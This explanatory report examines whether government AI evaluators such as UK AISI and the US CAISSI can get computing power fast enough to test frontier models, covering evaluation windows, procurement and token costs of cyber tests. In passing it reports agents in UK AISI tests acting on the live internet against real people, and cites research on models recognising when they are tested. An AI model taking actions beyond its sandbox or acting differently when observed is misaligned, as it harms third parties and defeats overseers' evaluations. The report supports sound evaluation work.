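# Can government AI evaluators get computing power fast enough to test frontier models?

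## What government evaluators do and where they need computing power

Government AI evaluators are public bodies that test AI models for dangerous abilities, such as skill at breaking into computer networks, and for unsafe behaviour. They focus on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and when possible test them before release. Testing requires compute, the processing capacity used to run or train AI models. Compute is measured in chips, chip-hours or money, and most of it comes from accelerators, which are chips (usually GPUs) designed for the arithmetic in AI models. Frontier developers own or rent far more accelerators than any evaluator does. An evaluator therefore either gets its own compute soon enough for it to be useful or runs its tests on machines controlled by the company it is testing.

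### The evaluators

The United Kingdom set up the first of these government evaluators in November 2023. Its founding mission, in the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, was to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from sudden advances in AI. It became the AI Security Institute (UK AISI) in February 2025. It is a research organisation inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, with more than 100 technical staff, about £66 million a year and priority access to public supercomputers. Its listed subjects include how far AI helps with cyber-attacks, how well developers' safeguards hold up, whether models behave as intended, and whether they could copy themselves or evade human control. It mostly tests frontier large language models, adding open-source models where relevant, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. It tests and advises but has no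 regulatory powers, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) note in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that it cannot compel a company to share a model.

Its American counterpart is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It began as the US AI Safety Institute. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established it in June 2025 as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and it has since taken its present name. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, its mandate is to lead unclassified evaluations of AI abilities that may threaten national security, especially in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It also assesses foreign systems, including for hidden backdoors. NIST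 records that in 2026, while still CAISI, it evaluated two Chinese models that anyone can download, DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and then Z.ai's GLM-5.2. It is formally an independent division of the Commerce Department, but its staff were informally reporting to a White House office, according to an Associated Press report that PBS News carried in November, *AP sources* (2026).

The European Union's AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act. It is mainly concerned with what the Act calls systemic risk, which the law presumes in any model trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Under the code of practice that accompanies the Act, developers should examine the risks of help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, loss of human control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. The office can appoint outside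 experts to run an evaluation on its behalf, and those experts would then have to find some of the computing power.

### One evaluation, from access to report

In spring 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Claude Mythos Preview, a model that the US developer Anthropic announced on 7 April. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes the work in unusual detail but omits the date when the institute's access began, so how long the testing took is unknown.

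The first tasks were capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model must find and exploit a weakness in a target system to retrieve a hidden piece of text called the flag. In each attempt, the model could process up to 2.5 million tokens (word-pieces) on the easier challenges and 50 million on the harder ones. The institute averaged results over five runs because the same model can succeed on one attempt and fail on the next. Mythos Preview solved 73% of the expert-level challenges. No model had solved any of these before April 2025.

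The institute next used a cyber range, a simulated network of many machines. "The Last Ones" is a 32-step attack on an imitation corporate network, which the institute estimates would take a human about 20 hours. An agent, meaning a model that software lets act over many steps, reads a description of the situation and writes a command. A simulated computer runs the command and returns the output to the model, which then writes the next command, and the loop repeats. Mythos Preview got ten attempts of up to 100 million tokens each, or up to a billion tokens for one model on one task. It finished the attack three times and completed 22 steps on average, against 16 for the next best model. It failed on a second range, "Cooling Tower", which imitates industrial control systems.

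The institute then published its results, cautioning that its ranges had no active defenders and that a larger token budget would probably have raised the scores. A month later it tested a newer version of the same model, which solved "The Last Ones" in six out of ten attempts and "Cooling Tower" in three (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). Evaluators that plan for only one round of testing per model will therefore underestimate the computing power they need.

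### Four uses of compute

An evaluation involves several kinds of computing work, done on different machines with different owners. The AI Security Institute's *Releasing AISI's Engineering Playbook*, from June 2026, gives the institute's own rough list of what researchers need: somewhere to run untrusted code, a way to manage and audit their calls to model providers, and compute to host models.

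Running the model under test takes the largest share of the accelerator work in a test like the one above. If the model is closed, meaning that its developer does not publish it for download, the developer normally runs it. The evaluator has API access, which means it sends text over a network to machines that the developer controls or rents, and gets text back. It needs no accelerators of its own for this part, but it depends on the developer for speed, for the number of simultaneous requests it may make, and for assurance that the model has not changed from one day to the next. Evaluators can also get deeper API access than customers do. For its cyber tests in summer 2026, UK AISI, as a trusted tester, had the developers' misuse filters switched off so that it could measure what the models could do without them.

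The evaluator normally supplies the simulated computers in which an agent works. These are mostly ordinary servers divided into virtual machines. They need processors and memory more than accelerators, and an evaluator can rent them from any cloud company. In the summer tests, UK AISI ran seven models on two ranges, for a total of 122 runs, inside its own research environment, with virtual machines separating the agents from its other systems, according to its *Incident Report*. Although this part of testing is cheaper, problems with it can still delay evaluations. In some of those runs, agents took actions on the live internet against real people. UK AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations while it tightened network controls and built live monitoring, a delay that more accelerators would not have shortened. It was able to resume most of the work only around 1 October, according to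 its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

Grading may need compute too. Checking whether a captured flag is correct takes almost none, but evaluators commonly use a second model to read long free-text answers about pathogens or records of an agent's thousands of steps. UK AISI's review of the 122 runs combined automated scanning of transcripts with manual analysis by experts. The evaluator chooses the grader and runs it either through another API or on its own accelerators. The API is easier, but using it may mean sending transcripts from one company's unreleased model through a competitor's servers, which the first company's confidentiality terms may well forbid.

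The remaining use, hosting or modifying a model, arises only when the evaluator has the model's weights. These are the numbers that the UK government's *Secure AI infrastructure* describes as "the trained parameters that encode a model's capabilities". Whoever has them can run the model on their own machines as often as they like, and the developer can't watch or withdraw it. They can also change the model, for instance by training it further until it stops refusing dangerous requests, or look inside it while it runs. The evaluator needs its own accelerators for all of this. A model with a trillion weights at one byte each fills about a terabyte of memory before it processes any tokens, so it has to be spread over several accelerators with fast links between them. Training it further takes several times more memory. The evaluator must also protect the weights from theft, which *Secure AI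 infrastructure* lists among the attacks that AI infrastructure must withstand.

How much compute an evaluator needs to own depends heavily on its access to the model. The weights of DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 are public, so the only obstacle to hosting them is hardware. Developers of closed frontier models have usually kept the weights and supplied the machines. That may be changing for some tests in the United States. Nextgov's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* (2026) reported that agreements from May 2026 with the three companies allow testing in classified environments. A classified network normally has no open connection to a developer's ordinary servers, so someone has to provide accelerators inside it.

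### The evaluation window and the lead time

Whether an evaluator can get compute fast enough depends on how the lead time compares with the evaluation window. The lead time runs from the decision to obtain compute until the first test run on that compute. The evaluation window runs from the evaluator's first access to a model until the model's release.

Section 3 of Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which President Donald Trump signed on 2 June 2026, gave federal agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework for government access to new models. Under the framework, developers can give the government access to "covered frontier models" for up to 30 days before they plan to release them to "other trusted partners". The National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence service, decides which models are covered, using a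 classified benchmark of their cyber abilities. Axios' *AI+ Government* noted that the order gives no role to CAISI, though the agencies must consult the director of NIST, CAISI's parent body.

An earlier draft of the executive order set the window at 90 days. *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI, cybersecurity* relays a Politico account that Trump planned to sign that version on 21 May but abruptly rejected it after speaking with David Sacks, his former AI adviser. Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* quotes Sacks calling the shorter window a "game changer" because AI companies could now take part "without delaying new model releases". That is a real argument from the companies' side, because a voluntary scheme that puts a developer three months behind its competitors may attract no volunteers. Evaluators are better off with a short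 window than with no model to test.

Still, 30 days is a maximum, and a developer that gives the government five days has also complied. The order counts the 30 days back from release to trusted partners, not from public release as several press summaries say. Release to partners can come much earlier. Anthropic, for example, shared Mythos Preview with some 150 organisations in cyber defence while it held back general publication. At a White House meeting on 4 August, officials encouraged companies to submit versions as close to public release as possible, people familiar with the talks told Axios' *Scoop* (2026). This makes sense because tests of early versions quickly become outdated, as the May results for Mythos show, but it pushes access towards the end of the process. The framework would also keep the models in high-security environments with detailed logs of who uses them. It is unclear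 whose accelerators those environments would contain, and the administration had still not published the framework by 13 October, when Conner (2026) wrote about it in *The Many Open Questions*.

If an evaluator waits until it has access to a model before ordering compute, the compute will arrive too late. The results can inform the release only if the lead time for the compute, plus the time to run the tests and write them up, fits within the access window. Suppose the tests and write-up take two weeks. A 30-day window then leaves 16 days to find the money, agree a contract, take delivery, install the machines and get them through a security review, which is implausibly short even for a simple order. The 90-day draft would have left 76 days, which would be quick for a government hardware purchase but conceivable for a simple order.

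The evaluator can avoid this problem only by arranging computing power before the window opens. It can have machines already in place, which removes the lead time L and reduces the condition to T ≤ W, or it can sign a contract with a cloud provider in advance that lets it draw on capacity within hours or days. Machines in place stand idle between models unless other researchers use them. On-call capacity costs less when nobody needs it, but unless the contract reserves it, the provider may have none to spare in the week a major model arrives. Either way, the evaluator has to commit before it knows details such as the model's size or how many tokens the model will need to show what it can do. It does know that more models are coming, which is enough to justify buying some capacity.

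More compute also shortens T, but only up to a point. Ten attempts at a cyber range can run at the same time on ten sets of machines. A single attempt cannot be split up this way because each command depends on the result of the one before, so T cannot be shorter than the longest attempt.

The order provides no new money for this work. Section 5 makes the whole order subject to available appropriations, and the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the order relies on existing appropriations and leaves unclear what resources will go into the benchmarking. The paper also warns that the review may be too short to identify the risks. If an agency must first move funds from another purpose, that adds to its lead time before it contacts a supplier.

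### What "fast enough" means

The answer depends on the span of time one has in mind, and an evaluator can succeed over one span and fail over another.

For a single test, evaluators get compute fast enough if it is ready on the day access to the model begins, rather than a month later, and if there is enough of it to finish the runs, the grading and the report before the model's release.

A yearly testing programme can tolerate a lead time of some months if it is planned for, since an order placed this spring can serve next winter's models, but it needs more computing power. The capacity has to cover every model the evaluator plans to test, including repeat runs, and the busiest weeks, when demand is above the annual average. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the US government worked with OpenAI before GPT-5.6's debut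 on 9 July 2026, and that Google said on 21 July it had given the government early access to its 3.5 Flash Cyber model. If each company had allowed a full 30 days before those dates, the two windows would have overlapped for 18 days. The UK's schedule was just as full. After Mythos in April and May and the 122 runs in July, UK AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September, before its release, though Anthropic reportedly withheld Mythos 5.1 from it that month, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*.

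The lead time for installing new chips has to be short compared with a hardware generation, the years for which a type of chip can run frontier models at a useful speed. Suppose a hardware generation lasts four years from the date the chip goes on sale, and a government takes two years to install it. Half of the chip's useful life is over before the first test. If the evaluator starts work on a replacement only when the old chips fall behind, it will spend the next two years testing new models on hardware that is too slow for them.

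## Four answers to the question

People who write about government testing of AI models give four kinds of answer. Some expect that money and flexible contracts would get evaluators the compute they need. Others would give evaluators time on publicly owned supercomputers, or let allied institutes share machines. Many would rather have evaluators test on developers' hardware. Some doubt that compute is the main constraint. Few of these writers focus on compute alone, so parts of each case come from budget plans, policy papers and proposals about oversight. Some organisations support more than one answer.

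### Buying or renting it

No single document argues this position in full, and its parts come mostly from American budget proposals. It starts from the premise that testing a model takes far less compute than training one. *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, a mid-2025 memo from the Federation of American Scientists, a US think tank, cites other researchers' suggestion that a cluster of 128 to 512 state-of-the-art GPUs would be enough to verify and evaluate frontier models. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on 16,000 GPUs, so even the upper figure is about 3% of one training cluster from 2024.

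If tests are that small, the bill is modest by government standards. After the release of Claude Mythos, the Institute for Progress, another think tank, estimated the cost of two versions of CAISI. A limited one would cost $26 million a year. One equipped to do everything the Trump administration's AI Action Plan assigns to CAISI would cost $84 million, roughly the price of one F-35 fighter jet. CAISI had about $15 million in fiscal 2026. The think tank budgets compute at 8% of the cost of staff and overheads, or a little under $6 million a year for the equipped version.

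The government could also find the money without a new law. According to the same think tank, NIST's main research account holds about $1.1 billion, and the agency's leaders can reallocate roughly 70% of it. The Commerce Department has a separate fund for one-off expenses, typically tens of millions of dollars a year, which would suit a hardware purchase. The White House requested $27 million for CAISI for fiscal 2027, including $16 million for an expansion that covers rapid testing of frontier systems.

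Outside groups have pressed Congress for more funding. On 21 April 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 25 other signatories, among them the Institute for Progress, Carnegie Mellon University and the software company Workday, wrote to the leaders of the House Appropriations Committee. They noted that Congress had given NIST $1.85 billion the year before, including $55 million for AI research and measurement, of which $10 million was for CAISI. They asked the committee to increase these sums, but named no figure and did not mention compute. The letter is good evidence that a broad coalition thought CAISI was short of money, but even if Congress granted the request in full, all the extra money could be spent on salaries instead of compute.

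Two months later the House Science Committee unanimously approved a bill to put CAISI into law with $20 million a year. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported that the bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called that sum "insufficient" and offered an amendment for $100 million, then withdrew it because nobody yet knew the right number. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* traces the $20 million to a ceiling set by the House Appropriations Committee, the same committee the 26 organisations had written to.

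Evaluators with money still need a contract to get compute, so the case for buying depends on contracts being quick. Renting should help. In its *UK Compute Roadmap* (2025), the UK government plans to buy cloud capacity alongside supercomputers because the cloud offers "flexibility, burst capacity, and accessibility". US agencies can sometimes use other transactions, which are agreements exempt from most procurement rules. The speed of contracting is the least argued part of the case. The Institute for Progress's costing does not discuss how long a compute contract takes. The Federation of American Scientists warns that highly secure computing has "significant lead times", and in its plan, construction of the most secure facility starts only 12 to 18 months after the project begins.

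### Using public supercomputers and sharing them

The British government has come closest to stating this view outright. In its roadmap, it guarantees UK AISI a dedicated share of the AI Research Resource, the country's pool of public supercomputers for AI. It says the institute needs reliable capacity in trusted surroundings to work "independently, flexibly, and at scale". The institute decides how to use its share.

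The rest of the argument depends on the government owning the machines. A government that is already building supercomputers for science can set aside part of them for testing without a separate purchase. It also sets the rules for who gets access first, and the roadmap includes a commitment to use the resource quickly in security emergencies. Scientists can keep the machines in use between model releases.

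American proposals borrow part of this approach. The Federation of American Scientists' 2025 memo would give an enlarged CAISI its own small cluster, cut off from outside networks, for the most sensitive work. Less sensitive tests would run at the Energy Department's national laboratories. The memo would also have NIST use its existing ties with those laboratories to get interim access to classified computers within six months. Transformer reports that some lawmakers have considered moving CAISI out of the Commerce Department, possibly to the Energy Department.

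The case for pooling computing power between countries has much less evidence behind it and rests mostly on inference. Britain and Canada agreed in May 2024 to share priority access to Britain's new compute, according to the UK government's *UK-Canada science of AI safety partnership* (2024). The Government of Canada's *Joint ministerial statement between Canada and the UK* adds that the two countries would share their computational resources more generally, and limits the British offer to joint research between the two institutes. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* lists joint funding among the ways the wider group of institutes could cooperate. Pooling would clearly appeal to a small country, which might test only a few models a year and could hardly justify its own cluster.

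Unlike scientists who share computers, the institutes would tend to want the machines in the same weeks, just before a major release. A common pool would therefore relieve the rush only if they divided the tests among themselves, which requires close coordination. The network's recent work has been on common methods of evaluation, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement*. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) describes the network's coordinating role as "increasingly nominal" since the United States withdrew from joint testing.

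### Testing on the developer's systems

A closed frontier model already runs on its developer's hardware, so an evaluator that tests it there doesn't need to buy chips. Testing there also avoids creating a second copy of the weights that could be stolen. Even the Federation of American Scientists' memo, which calls for a government cluster, acknowledges that CAISI could not host a model's weights at acceptable risk without a sufficiently secure cluster.

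Those who favour this route also doubt that public bodies can keep up. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compares political institutions facing AI to Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a full day to say hello. In *Send Them In*, the policy writer Anton Leicht argues that the AI companies are moving faster than government can follow. Neither is writing about buying chips, but if government is slow at everything to do with AI, it will presumably be slow at that too.

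Developers already let outsiders do some of this work. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* describes giving outside teams early versions of the company's models since GPT-4 and letting them apply their own methods. Anthropic submits its systems to CAISI and UK AISI before deployment, and supports testing by governments that have "appropriate technical capacity". The compute an outsider needs depends on the task. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, distinguishes assessments that check a developer's own tests from those that apply new methods. Reviewing someone else's methods takes almost no compute, while repeating a large agent test takes about as much as the original did.

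Some advocates would rather have outside groups do the testing than governments. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) calls for third parties to verify developers' safety and security claims with "deep, secure access to non-public information". One advantage it names is that the public would not have to depend entirely on governments' expertise, capacity and agility. Leicht wants the US government to back outside evaluators embedded in the companies, and gives four reasons: government lacks the talent, the outside groups already have working relationships with the developers, officials inside private companies would be too intrusive, and nobody knows which agency will end up in charge of AI. If one department builds capacity and another is put in charge, Leicht argues, that capacity is wasted. This worry applies to hardware at least as much as to staff. Leicht admits that evaluators who are friendly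 with their hosts may go easy on them, and calls this an open problem.

Secrecy is another difficulty, because a government may not want a developer to see its questions about biological weapons. UK AISI, Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined tried one remedy, described in *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025). OpenMined put a model and a set of biology questions inside a secure enclave, a sealed-off part of a computer that kept the model hidden from the evaluator and the questions hidden from the developer. The evaluation took less than two hours once both were in place. However, the model was GPT-2, a small public model from 2019, and the questions were also public. The trial showed that a company and a government body can agree to control a test jointly, but not that the method works on a model large enough to fill many accelerators.

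### Putting staff, access and legal authority first

The Institute for Progress's budget also supports the opposite argument, that evaluators mostly lack money for people. It allots about $6 million of $84 million to compute. The think tank puts the full cost of one technical employee at around $350,000 a year, so the whole compute budget would pay for about 16 of them. But this split is a planning ratio, and it would shift toward compute if each test needed much more computing power.

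Experts are hard to hire even with funding. Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, told a House hearing in July 2026 that the experts CAISI needs can easily earn more in the private sector, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* (2026). The America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* puts the top of the federal pay scales at around $250,000, a fraction of what industry pays. The House bill would also cap the number of "critical technical experts" CAISI could hire. Obernolte proposed an amendment to lift the cap but withdrew that one too.

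The evaluator also needs access to the model. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) finds that outside evaluators often receive limited access, limited information and little time. Apollo Research (2026), which tests models for deceptive behaviour, argues that evaluators need to inspect a model's internal workings because models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. It warns that without such inspection, governments may soon struggle to verify claims about loss of control. But an evaluator that gains deeper access and uses it on its own premises will need more accelerators.

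Another answer is that evaluators also need legal authority, because more chips would not let them test a model that its developer withholds, as Anthropic reportedly did with Mythos 5.1 in Britain, or make anyone act on the results. The Congressional Research Service notes that NIST's earlier access agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI left out other frontier companies. Transformer reports that CAISI tested Anthropic's models days before the government forced them offline, but that its findings seem to have had little influence on that decision. It also reports that in June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments. Amodei wants the law to require testing by qualified third parties and to let a government agency block or withdraw dangerous models, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. A mandate would also need measurement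 methods, thresholds and institutions to do the assessing. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), which reviews OpenAI's own plan for regulation, finds that these mostly do not exist yet.

Transformer contrasts CAISI with UK AISI, which has almost six times the funding and more than three times the staff. Developers' published reports on GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable credit the British institute with finding several vulnerabilities and CAISI with none. It is hard to tell from this how much compute matters, because the British institute has more compute as well as more money and staff.

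On 9 October 2026, in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu proposed that the Defense Department borrow the missing expertise by handing the testing to federally funded research and development centres. These are non-profit or university-run bodies that work for a sponsoring agency under agreements that restrict outside work. The four candidates include MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. Developers do not fund the centres, so the centres have no stake in the result. Liu objects that under Executive Order 14409 the NSA both helps to write the benchmark and decides which models meet it. Nobody outside the agency can catch its errors, which could delay a harmless model or miss a dangerous one. Developers also have less reason to volunteer if they cannot check that the agency treats every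 company alike.

The Federation also carries the plan in its announcement of new fellows, the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* (2026). It has five steps:

- The agencies that the order names write the classified benchmarks.
- A developer volunteers a model, the Defense Department issues a task order to a centre, and the developer gives that centre access.
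- The centre runs the tests in an isolated, secure computing environment and keeps full logs.
- It reports, for each standard, that the model exceeds the threshold, that it does not, or that the result is undetermined.
- The director of the NSA makes the final decision.

Liu's rough budget is $30–75 million for the first year, covering premises, new staff and computing power, and $20–50 million for each later year, with no separate figure for compute. Liu concedes that an extra assessor adds time and cost, but considers both manageable because the centres already have Defense Department contracts, secure facilities and technical staff. This argument is more persuasive about contracts than about compute. A task order under an existing agreement should be quicker than a new competition, but a secure building may not contain accelerators that can run a frontier model, and Liu does not specify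 whether developers would provide model weights or only API access. The timing is also tight. The centre would have to test the model before the government's 30 days of access begin, because the benchmark result determines whether the government asks for that access at all.

### Five questions that divide the answers

The amount of compute a test needs matters to all four answers. An ordinary agency budget can cover a few hundred accelerators, and if that is enough, it is reasonable to worry more about staff than about compute. If each new generation of models needs several times more, a budget that looks adequate this year will soon be too small, and the case for using public supercomputers or developers' machines gets stronger.

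Buying or renting compute works only if a government can sign a contract within weeks or a few months, or if officials sign well before they know which model they will test. Those who would instead test on developers' systems assume that signing takes much longer.

Britain has publicly promised its institute dedicated computing capacity, and American agencies have announced plans of their own. But a promise of priority access gives little assurance until an evaluator has run a test on the hardware.

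Hardware ageing affects buyers most, because a slow purchase is worthwhile only if the chips stay useful long after they arrive. Renting moves some of that risk to the cloud company.

The remaining disagreement is about independence, specifically whether a test on a developer's machines can be as trustworthy as one on the evaluator's own. If it can, governments have little reason to buy accelerators for testing closed models. Otherwise, they may have to accept the cost and delay of buying them.

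## How much compute an evaluation needs

An evaluator that tests a closed model through an API mainly uses tokens. The total is the number of tasks times the attempts per task times the tokens per attempt. Tokens per attempt vary most, from 2.5 million on UK AISI's easier capture-the-flag challenges to 10 billion in *MirrorCode*, a test of very long coding tasks from the research group Epoch AI. An evaluator that hosts the model itself needs accelerators, and the model's size sets the minimum number.

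### What larger token budgets reveal

Evaluators cap the number of tokens a model can use to keep tests affordable and comparable. The cap does little harm if a model that fails with a small token budget would also fail with a large one. UK AISI checked this by varying test-time compute, the compute a model uses while it works on a task. It published the main findings in *More compute, more capability* (July 2026). McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) give the technical detail in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*. They tested 12 frontier models on seven benchmarks, though no benchmark covered all 12.

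Each model made at least five attempts at every task. When the record of an attempt grew too long, the model replaced the earlier part with a summary and continued. Models could also submit more than one answer, and in some runs the software marked each answer right or wrong. For five of the benchmarks, McFadyen and colleagues calculated how much the average score rose when the budget increased from the largest that other evaluators typically use to the one in their own study.

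| Benchmark | Subject | Tasks | Usual budget (tokens) | Budget in this study | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TerminalBench 2.0 | Command-line work | 86 | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software engineering | 100 | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| FrontierMath | Mathematics | 12 | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert knowledge | 100 | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
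| HealthBench Hard | Medicine | 100 | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |
| Capture-the-flag suite | Cyber | 71 | not given | 50 million | not given |
| The Last Ones | Cyber range | 1 | not given | 100 million | not given |

The July post measures every gain from 1 million tokens instead. Raising the budget to 10 million improved performance by about 25% on the two software benchmarks, where 1 million is far below the largest usual budget. Performance rose by about 22% on maths and academic questions, though the budget for Humanity's Last Exam stopped at 5 million. The 22% may be higher than the table's 12 points or so because it is a relative increase. The post doesn't specify whether its figures are relative increases or percentage points. A lower starting point cannot explain the difference, since 1 million is already the usual budget for FrontierMath and well above the one for Humanity's Last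 Exam. Either way, an evaluator that still allows 1 million tokens for software tasks misses a large gain in performance, while one that already allows 16 million on SWE-Bench Pro gains almost nothing by nearly doubling it.

In the capture-the-flag suite, agents solved about six of the 71 tasks (8%) only when they had at least 10 million tokens, and some of those took up to 50 million. These tasks have little effect on the average score, but they are the ones a government most needs to know about because they show what a patient attacker could do with the model. No model finished The Last Ones, the 32-step network attack, with fewer than 30 million tokens. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, an earlier UK AISI study of seven models on two ranges, found that raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens brought gains of up to 59%, with no sign of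 levelling off.

UK AISI also estimates each model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human would take, at which the model succeeds 80% of the time. For the best models on narrow cyber tasks, the estimate rises from roughly 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens to 14 hours with 50 million. Progress also looks faster at the larger budget. Among models from the past year, the trend is about 60% steeper, so the horizon doubles in about five-eighths of the time. Newer models benefit more from the extra tokens, mostly by solving harder tasks and succeeding more consistently.

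The 14-hour figure is less certain than the 2-hour one. In May 2026 AISI said it kept the 2.5-million cap because, without it, models succeeded so often that the institute could not calculate a horizon. Its tasks were too short to show where the models would start to fail. The July estimates use a statistical method that accounts for runs cut off by the budget, but this method doesn't solve the problem of short tasks.

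More tokens did not help on every benchmark. On HealthBench, all six models stopped improving within the usual 16,000 tokens, and a budget 600 times larger added 0.3 points. On HealthBench, FrontierMath and SWE-Bench Pro, at least 92% of unsolved attempts ended with tokens left because the model kept repeating much the same answer. UK AISI's explanation is that an agent can run its code or try its exploit and see what happens, but gets no such feedback on its medical advice.

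An evaluator can also divide the same number of tokens among several short attempts instead of using them all on one long attempt. When McFadyen and colleagues split the HealthBench budget ten ways and counted the best answer, the success rate rose from 50% to 78%. Short attempts can run in parallel, which helps when an evaluator has little time. The method works much less well for long agent tasks, and on FrontierMath three of the newest models did worse with ten short attempts than with one long one.

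### How tokens grow with the length of a task

UK AISI took 78 of its cyber tasks and 211 software tasks from METR, a non-profit evaluator. For each task it found the successful run that used the fewest tokens and compared that number with the time a skilled human would need. The results follow a power law:

tokens ≈ k × (human time)^b

Here k is a constant and b lies between about 0.7 and 1.0. A task ten times as long takes ten times the tokens if b is 1.0, and about five times the tokens if b is 0.7.

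AISI also gives a rule of thumb that a task needs thousands of tokens if it takes a human a minute, millions if it takes an hour and billions if it takes a week. This is a faster increase than the fitted law predicts. Under that law, tokens should rise at most 60-fold between a one-minute task and a one-hour task, but under the rule of thumb they rise a thousandfold. Until AISI publishes its full analysis, the fitted exponent is probably the better guide for planning.

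The law describes the success that used the fewest tokens on each task, so a sensible budget must be higher. It also leaves out every task that no model has solved, and it predicts little about any single task. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) compared experts' difficulty ratings with token use on 500 coding tasks and found only a modest correlation. About 11% of the tasks rated as taking over an hour used fewer tokens than the average task rated as taking under 15 minutes. The 500 tasks cover a narrow range of lengths, though, and the study counted all the tokens agents used, including wasted ones. Human time can help an evaluator choose between 5 million tokens and 500 million, but not between 5 million and 10 million.

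### The price of 39 billion tokens

UK AISI first reported on large token budgets in March 2026, in *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*. It worked with Irregular, a company that runs its own cyber evaluations. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. In AISI's tests, the success rate rose by about the same number of percentage points each time the token budget doubled. The post gives the example of a model that might go from 5% at 2 million tokens to 30% at 50 million, a little over 5 points per doubling. At that rate, each further 5 points takes roughly twice as many additional tokens as the previous 5.

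Single runs were still cheap. At the 50-million limit, the institute paid about $10 per run on average, and always less than $60. Irregular's runs cost from under $1 on easy challenges to nearly $100 on some of the hardest.

Suppose an evaluator gives a new model 78 cyber tasks, with ten attempts at each and up to 50 million tokens per attempt. That is 780 attempts and up to 39 billion tokens. The test would cost $7,800 at $10 an attempt, or $46,800 at $60 an attempt.

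A current price list seems to give a far higher figure. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists prices of $8 per million tokens of input, which the model reads, and $40 per million tokens of output, which it writes. If all 39 billion tokens were input, they would cost $312,000, or 40 times the estimate from UK AISI's average.

Most of the gap comes from the way agents work. Before every step, the model reads the history of the task again. Say that history stays at about 100,000 tokens, and each step adds 2,000 tokens of results from the simulated computer and 1,000 tokens written by the model. After 500 steps the count stands at 50 million, although the model has written only half a million. The developer has already processed the other 97,000 tokens in each step and stored the result, which is called caching, so it charges much less for them. For Fable 5.2 the cached rate is $0.20 per million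 tokens, a fortieth of the full input price. Storing new text costs a quarter more than ordinary input, according to Anthropic's *Pricing*. The average price per million tokens is then:

0.97 × $0.20 + 0.02 × $10 + 0.01 × $40 ≈ $0.79

At that price, 39 billion tokens cost about $31,000, or $40 an attempt.

These proportions are an assumption, but they fit the one detailed cost available. Bowley (2026), in *AI “Watershed Moment” or expensive pen tester?*, cites UK AISI's own paper as reporting that its best 100-million-token run with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 cost about $80. At the prices for that model listed in *Self-Programmed Execution for Language-Model Agents* (2026), the assumed proportions give $86. The proportions differ for short tasks. In that paper's system, command-line tasks averaged 87,000 tokens each, and only a little over half were cached. An evaluator therefore can't infer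 much about cost from a token total without knowing what kind of tokens they were. *A Taste of the Bitter Lesson in Automated Theorem Proving* (2026) found that output cost up to 100 times as much as cached input on the price lists it used, and for Fable 5.2 the ratio is 200.

Caching explains only part of the gap, because $10 is too little for a full run. Even at $0.25 per million tokens, the cached rate for OpenAI's GPT-5.4, 50 million tokens cost $12.50. The average attempt probably ended early, as happens when an agent captures the flag. So the test could use at most 39 billion tokens, and a strong model would use fewer.

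The next table prices the same 780 attempts at two budgets. It assumes that cost rises in proportion to tokens.

| Basis for the price | 50 million tokens per attempt | 1 billion tokens per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| UK AISI's average cost | $7,800 | $156,000 |
| UK AISI's highest cost | $46,800 | $936,000 |
| Fable 5.2, mostly cached input | $31,000 | $620,000 |
| Fable 5.2, all input at full price | $312,000 | $6.2 million |

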